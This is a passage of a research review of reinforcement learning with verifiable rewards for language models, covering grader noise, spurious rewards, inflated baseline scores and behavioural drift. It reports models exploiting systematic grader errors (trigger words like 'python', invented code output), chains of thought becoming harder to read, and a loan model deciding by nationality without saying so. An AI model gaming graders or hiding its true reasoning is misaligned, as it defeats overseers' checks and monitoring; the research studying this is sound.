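The gap is 1 when the grader makes no errors, 0.8 when it flips 10% of rewards, 0.2 at 40%, and zero at 50%. If the grader instead accepts a fraction a of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a fraction b of right ones (false negatives), the gap is 1 − a − b.

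Flipping 40% of rewards is equivalent to keeping 20% of them and replacing the other 80% with coin flips, since half of the coin flips match the true reward. In general, flipping a share e of the rewards is equivalent to replacing a share 2e with coin flips. The coin flips don't push the model in any particular direction on average, so it can still learn from the remaining true rewards, only more slowly.

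Noisy grading weakens GRPO's learning signal more on some problems than on others, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. On a problem the model solves half the time, flipping 40% of the rewards reduces the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers to a fifth of its noise-free value. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, the flips also raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.49, and the difference falls to about an eighth.

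Grader noise has the worst effect on problems that the model always gets wrong. A perfect grader gives every answer to these problems the same reward, so the model doesn't change. A grader that flips 10% of rewards will reward at least one of eight wrong answers 57% of the time, and GRPO then makes an update of the usual size based on purely random reward. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, reports that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points from flipping 10% of individual rewards, but at most 2 points from reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups. These random updates may explain the difference, because reversing a group of equal rewards leaves them equal, so there is still no update.

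*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipping unit test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems. The table shows the model's accuracy after two passes through about 10,000 training problems, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Gap | Final accuracy |
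|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Accuracy rises with the gap, and the coin-flip grader in the fifth row added only 0.6 points, far less than coin flips added to Qwen2.5-Math's maths score. The last row is harder to explain, because a gap of −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a perfect grader added only eight points. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that this gap should push the model less than a tenth as hard as a perfect grader does. I suspect failing is easier to learn than succeeding, since a single habit, such as writing programs that don't run, is enough to fail every problem. Rad and colleagues point out that responses may also have grown too long and been cut off, which would have lowered the gap further.

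Their theory predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning, so a model with a noisy grader eventually catches up. The runs were too short to check this. Even in theory, the prediction fails under a KL penalty, because training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model. With a weaker reward, training settles closer to the original model, and longer training does not help.

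*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models can tolerate noisy rewards. Its Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on maths with 40% of rewards flipped, and 75% with none flipped. But it started at 5%, whereas *Mirage or Method?* measured 40.8% for the same model on MATH-500, so much of the rise was probably a change in how it presented its answers. Lv and colleagues also reached a peak above 70% by rewarding phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers. Because the model can improve this much without information about correctness, it is a poor test of how much of that information survives the noise. *Checking the Checkers* found that Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant. It collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, when the gap between the reward rates for correct and wrong answers was still 0.4.

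### Systematic errors teach the error

Real graders rarely err at random. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. If the errors were random, gaps of this size would only slow training. But a rule tends to reject particular notations, and a judge tends to accept particular phrases. Because these systematic errors depend on the response, the model being trained can learn to trigger or avoid them.

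Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, the variant of GRPO with a raised clipping limit. In each run, they added one kind of error to an otherwise perfect grader.

| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
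| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Egashira and colleagues raised Qwen's starting score to 53.3% just by making its sampling less random, so the 64.3% it reached with "Certainly" is a smaller improvement than its original starting score suggests.

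At the start, the grader's error meant that a response containing the favoured word always earned 1, while any other response earned 1 only if it was right, about one time in five. The models therefore learned to use the word. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every response earned 1, so the reward was effectively constant and the models could learn nothing more from it.

How much the models' performance had dropped by then depended on the behavior that accompanied the rewarded word. After "Certainly", they still did the arithmetic step by step, but after "python" they wrote code that was never run and made up its output, giving −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. Rewarding "python" had raised Qwen2.5-Math's score, so whether such a reward error does harm depends on how the habit it reinforces affects the particular model's performance on the task.

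Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call conditional advantage. For a given phrase, it is the average advantage that a perfect grader would have given to the responses containing that phrase before training. They then trained a separate model with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it left the model endlessly repeating its instructions, with a final accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model trained with it stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

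The grader's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted answers to one side of the correct value, the grader made fewer errors at first, but the models finished with lower accuracy, apparently because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic rejection was less harmful. In one run the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated English words that made the language detector fail. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

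While a model is learning a grader's systematic error, the reward has little in common with random reward, because it carries information, though about the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language model judge that accepted responses that opened with empty reasoning phrases. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

### Wrong answer keys and equal rewards

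Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that a label affects training only if the model can produce responses that match it. If the answer key wrongly gives 17 and no rollout ends in 17, every rollout earns 0 and the model doesn't change. But if 17 is a mistake the model often makes, training reinforces it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that replacing correct labels with a model's own wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

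Equal rewards within a group are also common when the answer key is right. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight rollouts will contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, 92% will. These groups carry no more information than coin-flip rewards, but they add no noise, so they mainly waste computation. DAPO discards them.

### Correct rewards that do not help

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems that models failed to learn even though they occasionally produced a correct rollout, and GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage. They trained three small models on maths problems with correct rewards and called a problem hard if the model initially solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts. They called a hard problem "unlearnable" if at least one rollout earned a reward during training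 but the final model still solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 attempts.

They did each training run three times, and the table lists a problem as unlearnable or learned only if it had the same result in all three. The last row includes problems with no correct rollout in at least one run.

| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
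| Learned | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No correct rollout | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The label "unlearnable" is somewhat harsh, since it would still apply to a problem whose success rate rose from 1% to 9%. But the same problems stayed below the threshold in three separate runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain their low success rates.

Chen, He and Zhao looked for one in the gradients. If g_i is the gradient that makes correct responses to problem i more likely, a small step of size η along it changes the log probability of correct responses to problem j by about

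$$\eta\; g_i \cdot g_j.$$

Problems whose gradients point the same way therefore help each other. For 100 problems in each group, the researchers computed gradients from correct rollouts of the initial model and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the similarity between easy problems was mostly above 0.7. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarity to the other groups, and even to each other, so progress on other problems did little to help the model solve them.

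Part of this difference may be due to sampling noise. When the model rarely solves a problem, there are few correct rollouts to average, which makes the average noisier and lowers its cosine similarity even when the underlying directions agree.

A simpler reason may be that the model reached correct answers through faulty working. On one problem about the volume of a region, it described the region as a square, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied it by an unexplained 1/8 to get the correct answer, 32. Rewarding that answer reinforced a method that doesn't work on other problems. GPT-5-mini rated the working in correct responses lower on unlearnable problems than on learned ones, and the difference grew during training.

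Several remedies failed, mostly in tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B:

- Replaying earlier successes, so that every problem had one correct rollout in each group of eight, did not close the gap between learned and unlearnable problems.
- Raising the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty made no difference.
- Training only on the unlearnable problems, with 64 rollouts each, brought no meaningful improvement.
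- Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model improved the other problems but not these.
- The model learned simpler subproblems written by GPT-5, but this barely helped it with the originals. Similar problems with changed numbers did not help much either.
- Training on the easier problems first did not help.

The failure of supervised fine-tuning is the clearest sign that these problems differ from random reward. If the reward only lacked information, worked solutions should have supplied it. The model receives rewards without improving, as it might if they were random, but the obstacle seems to lie in the model.

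Chen, He and Zhao found higher gradient similarity on hard problems in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B mid-trained on 20 billion tokens. They did not report whether those problems then became learnable.

### Preparing a model for weak rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier training changes what a model gets from poor rewards. It used three settings: only eight training problems, labels of which 70% were the model's most common wrong answer, and rewards for agreeing with the majority vote.

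Llama3.2-3B-Instruct did badly in all of them. With eight problems, it came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach the same stage and had gained 29.7 points. Llama was largely memorising answers, often with working that did not support them, and its training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones. Once a model has memorised its few problems, nearly all its rollouts earn the same reward, so there is little left to learn from.

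Rahman and colleagues then prepared the base version of Llama3.2-3B in four ways. They first trained some versions on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train every version on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only.

| Preparation | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
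| Solutions only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Reasoning traces | modest gain | no gain | modest gain |
| Maths text, then solutions only | no substantial gain | modest gain | no substantial gain |
| Maths text, then reasoning traces | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

Reasoning traces were the deciding factor with scarce data and with majority voting. With wrong labels, they were not enough on their own, and the extra maths text mattered more. The traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of showing the reasoning.

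None of these settings has a reward that is close to random. A common wrong answer gives the model a consistent target, much like the incorrect-label reward that helped Qwen2.5-Math. The model also had more than weak rewards to help it recover. Rahman and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, so the model had already received reliable information about correctness before reinforcement learning began.

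## Published gains from reinforcement learning, re-examined

A reported gain from reinforcement learning is the difference between a test score before training and one after it. The reward may account for only part of that difference. Drift or a new answer format can also change the score, and a starting score that is too low exaggerates the gain. One way to isolate the reward's contribution is to repeat the training with an uninformative reward and compare the results. Researchers in machine translation made this comparison several years before anyone trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards.

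### A constant reward in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, used REINFORCE to further train a model that translated German into English. The reward was an estimate of BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Training raised the model's BLEU on a news test set from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

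A constant reward would have changed nothing under GRPO, but REINFORCE without a baseline still raises the probability of whatever the model samples. Choshen and colleagues simulated single steps of this kind from 10,000 realistic token distributions. The ten most likely tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it. Because the rarer losses were larger, this alone proves little, but average entropy also fell slightly, from 2.9 to 2.85. The researchers suspected that this "peakiness effect" had improved the translations and that the reward had contributed little.

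They also suggested why an informative reward might achieve so little. In their simulations, the best token became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second choice. In the real model, when the correct token was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

Both gains were only about 0.4 points, though, so the scores may be equal just because the model had already trained on the same data and had little left to learn. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) tested this by moving a translation model to a new kind of text, transcribed talks. The table shows BLEU after training and the rise in the average probability of the most likely token.

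| Training on the new text | BLEU | Rise in top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 | 89% |
| BLEU reward, average reward subtracted | 24.53 | 95% |
| BLEU reward, five translations compared | 27.08 | 104% |

The constant reward produced the most peaked model but did not improve its score. On familiar text, no method gained more than about 0.6 points, and the constant reward gained 0.01. So peakiness is a poor explanation of the gains, and the reward matters when the model can learn from it. Choshen and colleagues' control correctly showed that their own gain was no evidence of learning from BLEU, but the result did not extend to other tasks.

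### Starting scores that were too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, several of which used random rewards or no reward from outside the model. They compared the starting model's score in each paper with the developer's official figure or with a standardised evaluation from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers had reported too low a score for the starting model, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the official or standardised figure for the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu attribute the low starting scores to ordinary testing problems, such as answers the grader could not parse, unsuitable sampling settings, low limits on response length and prompts without worked examples.

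The table shows how much difference this makes on MATH-500. One of the seven papers, Wang and colleagues (2025), studies one-shot training, which uses a single problem. The last two rows add *Mirage or Method?*, which was not among the seven.

| Model and reward | Reported scores | Reported gain | Standardised starting score | Gain over that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 → 70.8 | 21.4 | 64.3 | 6.5 |
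| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct (Shao and colleagues) | 49.4 → 78.5 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one problem (Wang and colleagues) | 36.0 → 73.6 | 37.6 | 51.7 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random (*Mirage or Method?*) | 40.8 → 57.5 | 16.7 | 64.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct (*Mirage or Method?*) | 40.8 → 71.0 | 30.2 | 64.6 | 6.4 |

The last column mixes results from two test set-ups. A better set-up might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, and the original gain would then remain. Testing both models in both set-ups would settle this, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and the models' individual answers.

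Hochlehnert and colleagues partly answer this question, because they tested trained and untrained models in the same way. The three models in the middle rows below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were trained with informative rewards.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
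| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Alibaba's finished version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The trained models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, about the same as the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues measured after training with correct rewards. So the standardised set-up seems to help the untrained model much more than the trained ones. The comparison is indirect because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that a large part of the reported gain came from learning to adapt to a poor set-up. The remaining gain of 12 to 15 points looks real on MATH-500, though little of it carried over to AIME 2025.

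Results were worse for small models that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 points reported for the Open-RS models, and most of the other models they tested showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the exception, improving from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025.

The most striking evidence about starting scores comes from Shao and colleagues themselves, in a follow-up post to Spurious Rewards. They put each test question inside placeholder text from LaTeX's lipsum command, the mock Latin typesetters use to fill a page. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The lipsum prompt also beat the prompts from SimpleRL-Zoo and from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

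Allowing for chance error, the mock Latin filler text added about as much as training on coin-flip rewards did. The filler contains no mathematics, so the default prompt must have been lowering the model's performance. This doesn't prove that the filler and the coin-flip rewards had the same effect on the model, since they could have corrected its answers to different problems. Comparing which answers each one corrected would help to tell.

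### One training problem, or no answer key

If much of a gain comes from making a model use abilities it already has, even very limited supervision should produce it. Wang and colleagues' one-shot result fits this idea, as do methods that need no answer key. Some of these methods reward agreement with the model's own majority vote, while others lower the model's entropy to make it more confident.

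*Mirage or Method?* tested both kinds of label-free training on two model families. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Before | Majority vote | Entropy lowered | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 56.4 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 | 62.7 |
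| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The answer key made almost no difference to either model on MATH-500, but it accounted for nearly all of the improvement on SynLogic. This is because majority voting rewards a model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of its attempts and the rest are spread over many wrong answers, the majority vote is right, and training can raise the 40% towards 100%. But if it gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, the vote rewards the wrong answer. Lowering entropy has much the same effect, because it also favours the most common answer.

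*Mirage or Method?* reports that one-shot training generally helps with the kind of task the example comes from, whichever model is trained. Shao and colleagues found that it mostly failed for models outside the Qwen family, but they tested only mathematics, which may explain the difference.

Both models needed answer keys on SynLogic, so the choice of task mattered more here than the choice of model family. If a paper reported only the first row of the table, readers could reasonably conclude that answer keys are unnecessary.

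### New abilities or more reliable ones

Even a gain that clearly depends on correct rewards doesn't show what the model learned. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the MinervaMath benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

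A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model solves problem A on 10% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

With so many attempts, a model may reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems each model had solved. On the school-level GSM8K test, the starting model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of its 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution must pass a whole set of tests.

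Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety in trained models, but they tested at most ten attempts per problem. DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards and not from reinforcement learning itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME 2025 problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

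$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0.$$

The untrained model found the right answer, 117, in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while training that also rewarded intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

The step-by-step reward was a marking scheme specific to this problem. A larger language model checked each response for five steps, such as setting up the factorisation, and awarded 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for them. Later steps were worth more to discourage the model being trained from completing only the easy ones. The answer 118, which comes from counting x = y = 0 twice, earned 0.6, and the correct answer, 117, earned 1. Responses lost credit for repeating the same reasoning or leaving the final answer unboxed.

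This is good evidence that a more detailed reward can speed up learning, but weak evidence against Yue and colleagues. The starting model succeeded on 3.9% of attempts, which gives it about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 64, so by their measure it could already solve the problem. Clay and colleagues also trained and tested on the same problem, so their result doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other problems.

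The detailed rewards also failed when the starting model never succeeded. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, using either an all-or-nothing reward or one that gave partial credit for getting close. Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.5% to 10.0% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 48.8% with partial credit. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and still never did after training with either reward. A version of the AIME model that they had first trained away from the solution also stayed at zero. However, its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a response could earn without the right answer, so it had apparently relearned many of the steps.

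Work from 2026 has not ended the dispute. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked changes in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during training. Most of the early change concerned layout, such as step breaks and the markers around a final answer. When they added the patterns that training had strengthened to the untrained model's activity, its accuracy under a grader that required the trained format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% from training. Accuracy under a grader that ignored format changed much less.

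Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy with format ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better layout can't explain. Du and colleagues also sampled an untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 29 problems that only the trained version had solved at first. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%, so these problems were well within its ability.

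The main opposing result is ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Du and colleagues cite as evidence that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can also take a model beyond its starting ability.

Part of the disagreement is about where to draw the line. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and it is debatable whether raising that to 90% creates an ability or makes one reliable. Mao and colleagues avoid the question by asking what training can achieve from a given starting point. For a model with parameters θ₀ and a training budget B, they define its reachability as

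$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\,],$$

the best average performance J that any permitted training procedure 𝒜 can produce. The rules can permit correct rewards or only random ones, which puts the reward's contribution in terms an experiment can address. An experiment can only establish a lower bound, though, since a procedure that nobody has tried might do better.

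### Checks on a reported gain

A reader of a new paper should first check the starting score. The authors should test the untrained model with a prompt that suits it, enough tokens to finish its answers and a grader that can parse them, and test the trained model in the same way. They should choose the prompt on separate problems, because picking the best of many prompts on the test itself inflates the score. If the untrained model matches the trained model's score with a good prompt, the gain didn't require training. The training may still be useful, since the trained model performs well without that prompt.

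Both testing and training need several seeds. Repeating the test measures how much scores vary because answers are sampled randomly. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between repeated tests and recommend at least ten repetitions on small benchmarks. Measuring the variation from training requires separate training runs. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two rewards' averages has a standard error of about 8 points with three runs per reward. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 32 runs per reward, so checking for small effects takes a lot of compute. More seeds also can't correct an error in the starting score, which biases every run's measured gain in the same direction.

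Shao and colleagues recommend testing more than one model family because results can depend on one model's pretraining. A failure in a second family doesn't show that the first gain was false, since the second model may lack a skill that the method needs, or the settings may not suit it. Success in two families is weaker evidence if both were trained on similar data, so the tasks should vary as well.

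A model can't have memorised the answers to problems written after it was trained, but it may have practised on similar ones. A smaller gain on the newer problems may also only mean that they are harder. AIME has so few problems that it can easily miss a modest improvement. Researchers can generate as many new problems as they need, but these may not use the skill that training improved, which is a weakness of Wu and colleagues' arithmetic test.

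Comparing against matching runs with random rewards is the most direct test of what the reward contributes. In *Mirage or Method?*, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B by 13.5 points more than random ones on MATH-500 and 32.4 points more on SynLogic. These differences measure how much the information in the reward added in those experiments. The rest of the gain from correct rewards may not have the same causes as the gain from random rewards, since the two kinds of training can improve a model in different ways. In Qwen2.5-Math, for example, the switch to code accounted for most of the gain from coin-flip rewards but only a quarter of the gain from correct rewards.

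A comparison of correct and random rewards must use the same algorithm for both runs, because Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards changed accuracy under GRPO but not under RLOO. Both runs should also update the model about equally often, but correct rewards are much more likely than coin flips to give every response in a group the same reward, and such groups produce no update. Shuffling the correct rewards among the responses to each prompt would fix this mismatch, although the answer key would still influence which prompts changed the model.

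The developers of OLMo 3 used random rewards to check for contamination. Clay and colleagues, citing the *Olmo 3* report, say that random rewards do not artificially raise the model's scores. This means that, with this particular training recipe, gains under correct rewards are unlikely to come from the training process alone.

The lack of a rise in scores is weaker evidence that the model's data was clean. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct barely improved under any reward, yet Alibaba made it from a model that can complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their opening words. A rise would not have proved contamination either, because some of Mao and colleagues' random-reward runs with different settings raised OLMo 3's score on newly generated problems.

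## Changes in behaviour that the reward does not check

Controls such as random rewards and new test problems help explain a test score, but most of what a model does has no effect on its score. A maths grader, for example, does not check the working. A 500-token response with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token involves about 216 bits of choice, and a reward of 0 or 1 gives at most one bit of information about those choices.

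Even a perfect grader rewards or penalizes a feature of a response at random if that feature is unrelated to correctness. Suppose eight of 16 rollouts are right, and the model opens half of its responses with a compliment, whether or not the answer is right. GRPO gives right answers an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so the pushes on the compliment cancel on average. Within one group, however, chance typically leaves a net push of about 2 toward or away from the compliment, which grows to about 20 over 100 prompts.

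Even a weak association with correctness soon outweighs chance. If the compliment appears in 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, for example, it gets an average push of +0.8 per prompt, or +80 over 100 prompts.

### Four routes to drift

Behaviour can drift, meaning change in ways that the reward neither asked for nor checked, by at least four routes.

| Route | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
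|---|---|---|
| Random walk | noise in the updates changes behaviour | runs that differ only in their random draws move in different directions |
| Amplification | training strengthens what the model already tends to do | runs from one model move the same way, and runs from another model may not |
| Survival of a habit | a habit once coincided with reward, and later training does not remove it | suppressing the habit does not lower the reward |
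| Generalisation | the model learns a role or disposition from the reward and applies it elsewhere | reversing the reward reverses the change |

Qwen2.5-Math's growing use of Python under coin-flip rewards looks like amplification. The game-playing agents that ran to a corner while waiting for a reward probably had a habit that training had not removed. These causes can also combine, since a random walk may produce a habit that later training does not remove.

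*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides a rare measurement of how fast a skill drifts when the reward does not check it. Models judged whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. If a model answered that it did not, the model had to support this verdict by listing everything that did follow. In most runs a program checked the list. In "lottery" runs this verdict was rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, so the quality of the list did not affect the reward.

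In two lottery runs where the model kept writing these lists, 77% of them were valid at the end of training, the same as at the start. Rewards for valid proofs on other puzzles may have helped to preserve this skill. In the matching runs, the program's checks raised the figure to 86% and 87%.

### Reasoning text that becomes harder to follow

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it partly to look for signs of bad intent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied what happens to this text when only the final answer earns a reward. They trained small base models from three families on GSM8K's school maths problems. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others used supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, with five seeds for each method.

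To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other models then guessed the trained model's answer from the truncated reasoning, without seeing the problem. Sullivan and Koller also repeated the test with "sibling" readers, which were trained from the same starting model with the same method but different seeds.

The table gives the area between the legibility curves for the two training methods. A negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

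| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Other models reading | Siblings reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

(The starting accuracy counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the untrained models often carried on and invented more questions.)

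The changes in Llama's text were fairly mild. Llama became repetitive and sometimes misdescribed its steps. In one solution it called a $100 grooming bill the cost of the dog, and in another it wrote that 2 − 25 = 23. Both final answers were right, so both solutions would have earned full reward.

Sullivan and Koller argue that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Their explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also complicates the result, because that method trains every run to write in the style of the same solutions, which should make the text clearer and siblings easier to read. The negative numbers therefore don't show how far reinforcement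 learning moved the text from its starting point.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that rewarding only answers permits unlimited language drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning limits it. The proof does not show that training is likely to cause such drift. They prove separately that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, which they take as a sign that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance.

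That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because its measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes make mistakes on problems, so a model that never makes mistakes has drifted infinitely far from them by this measure, even if it explains every step in perfect English.

They did not test a remedy, but they cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek found that a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance.

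### Reasoning that the answer no longer needs

Sullivan and Koller checked that their models' answers still depended on the chain of thought. When they replaced a chain of thought with one from another problem, the trained Llama models' original answers became much less probable. Other models can write reasoning that hardly affects their answers, which some researchers call vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

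The standard example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study that trained a seven-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned it in its reasoning.

In the proposed explanation, the model might happen to approve a Canadian early in training after writing about the applicant's steady income. The reward reinforces the whole response, including the remarks about income. Later the model learns to decide directly from nationality. The remarks no longer affect the decision, but the reward gives the model no reason to stop writing them.

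The experiments show that the model learned the rule but seldom stated it. In a follow-up test, the trained model made mostly the same decisions when it had to answer without writing any reasoning. The explanation of how the useless text arose is still a hypothesis. It has the same gap as other explanations based on lucky rewards, because remarks about income also appear in responses that training penalises. The effects of rewards and penalties on these remarks should cancel out unless the remarks were associated with correct decisions for a while.

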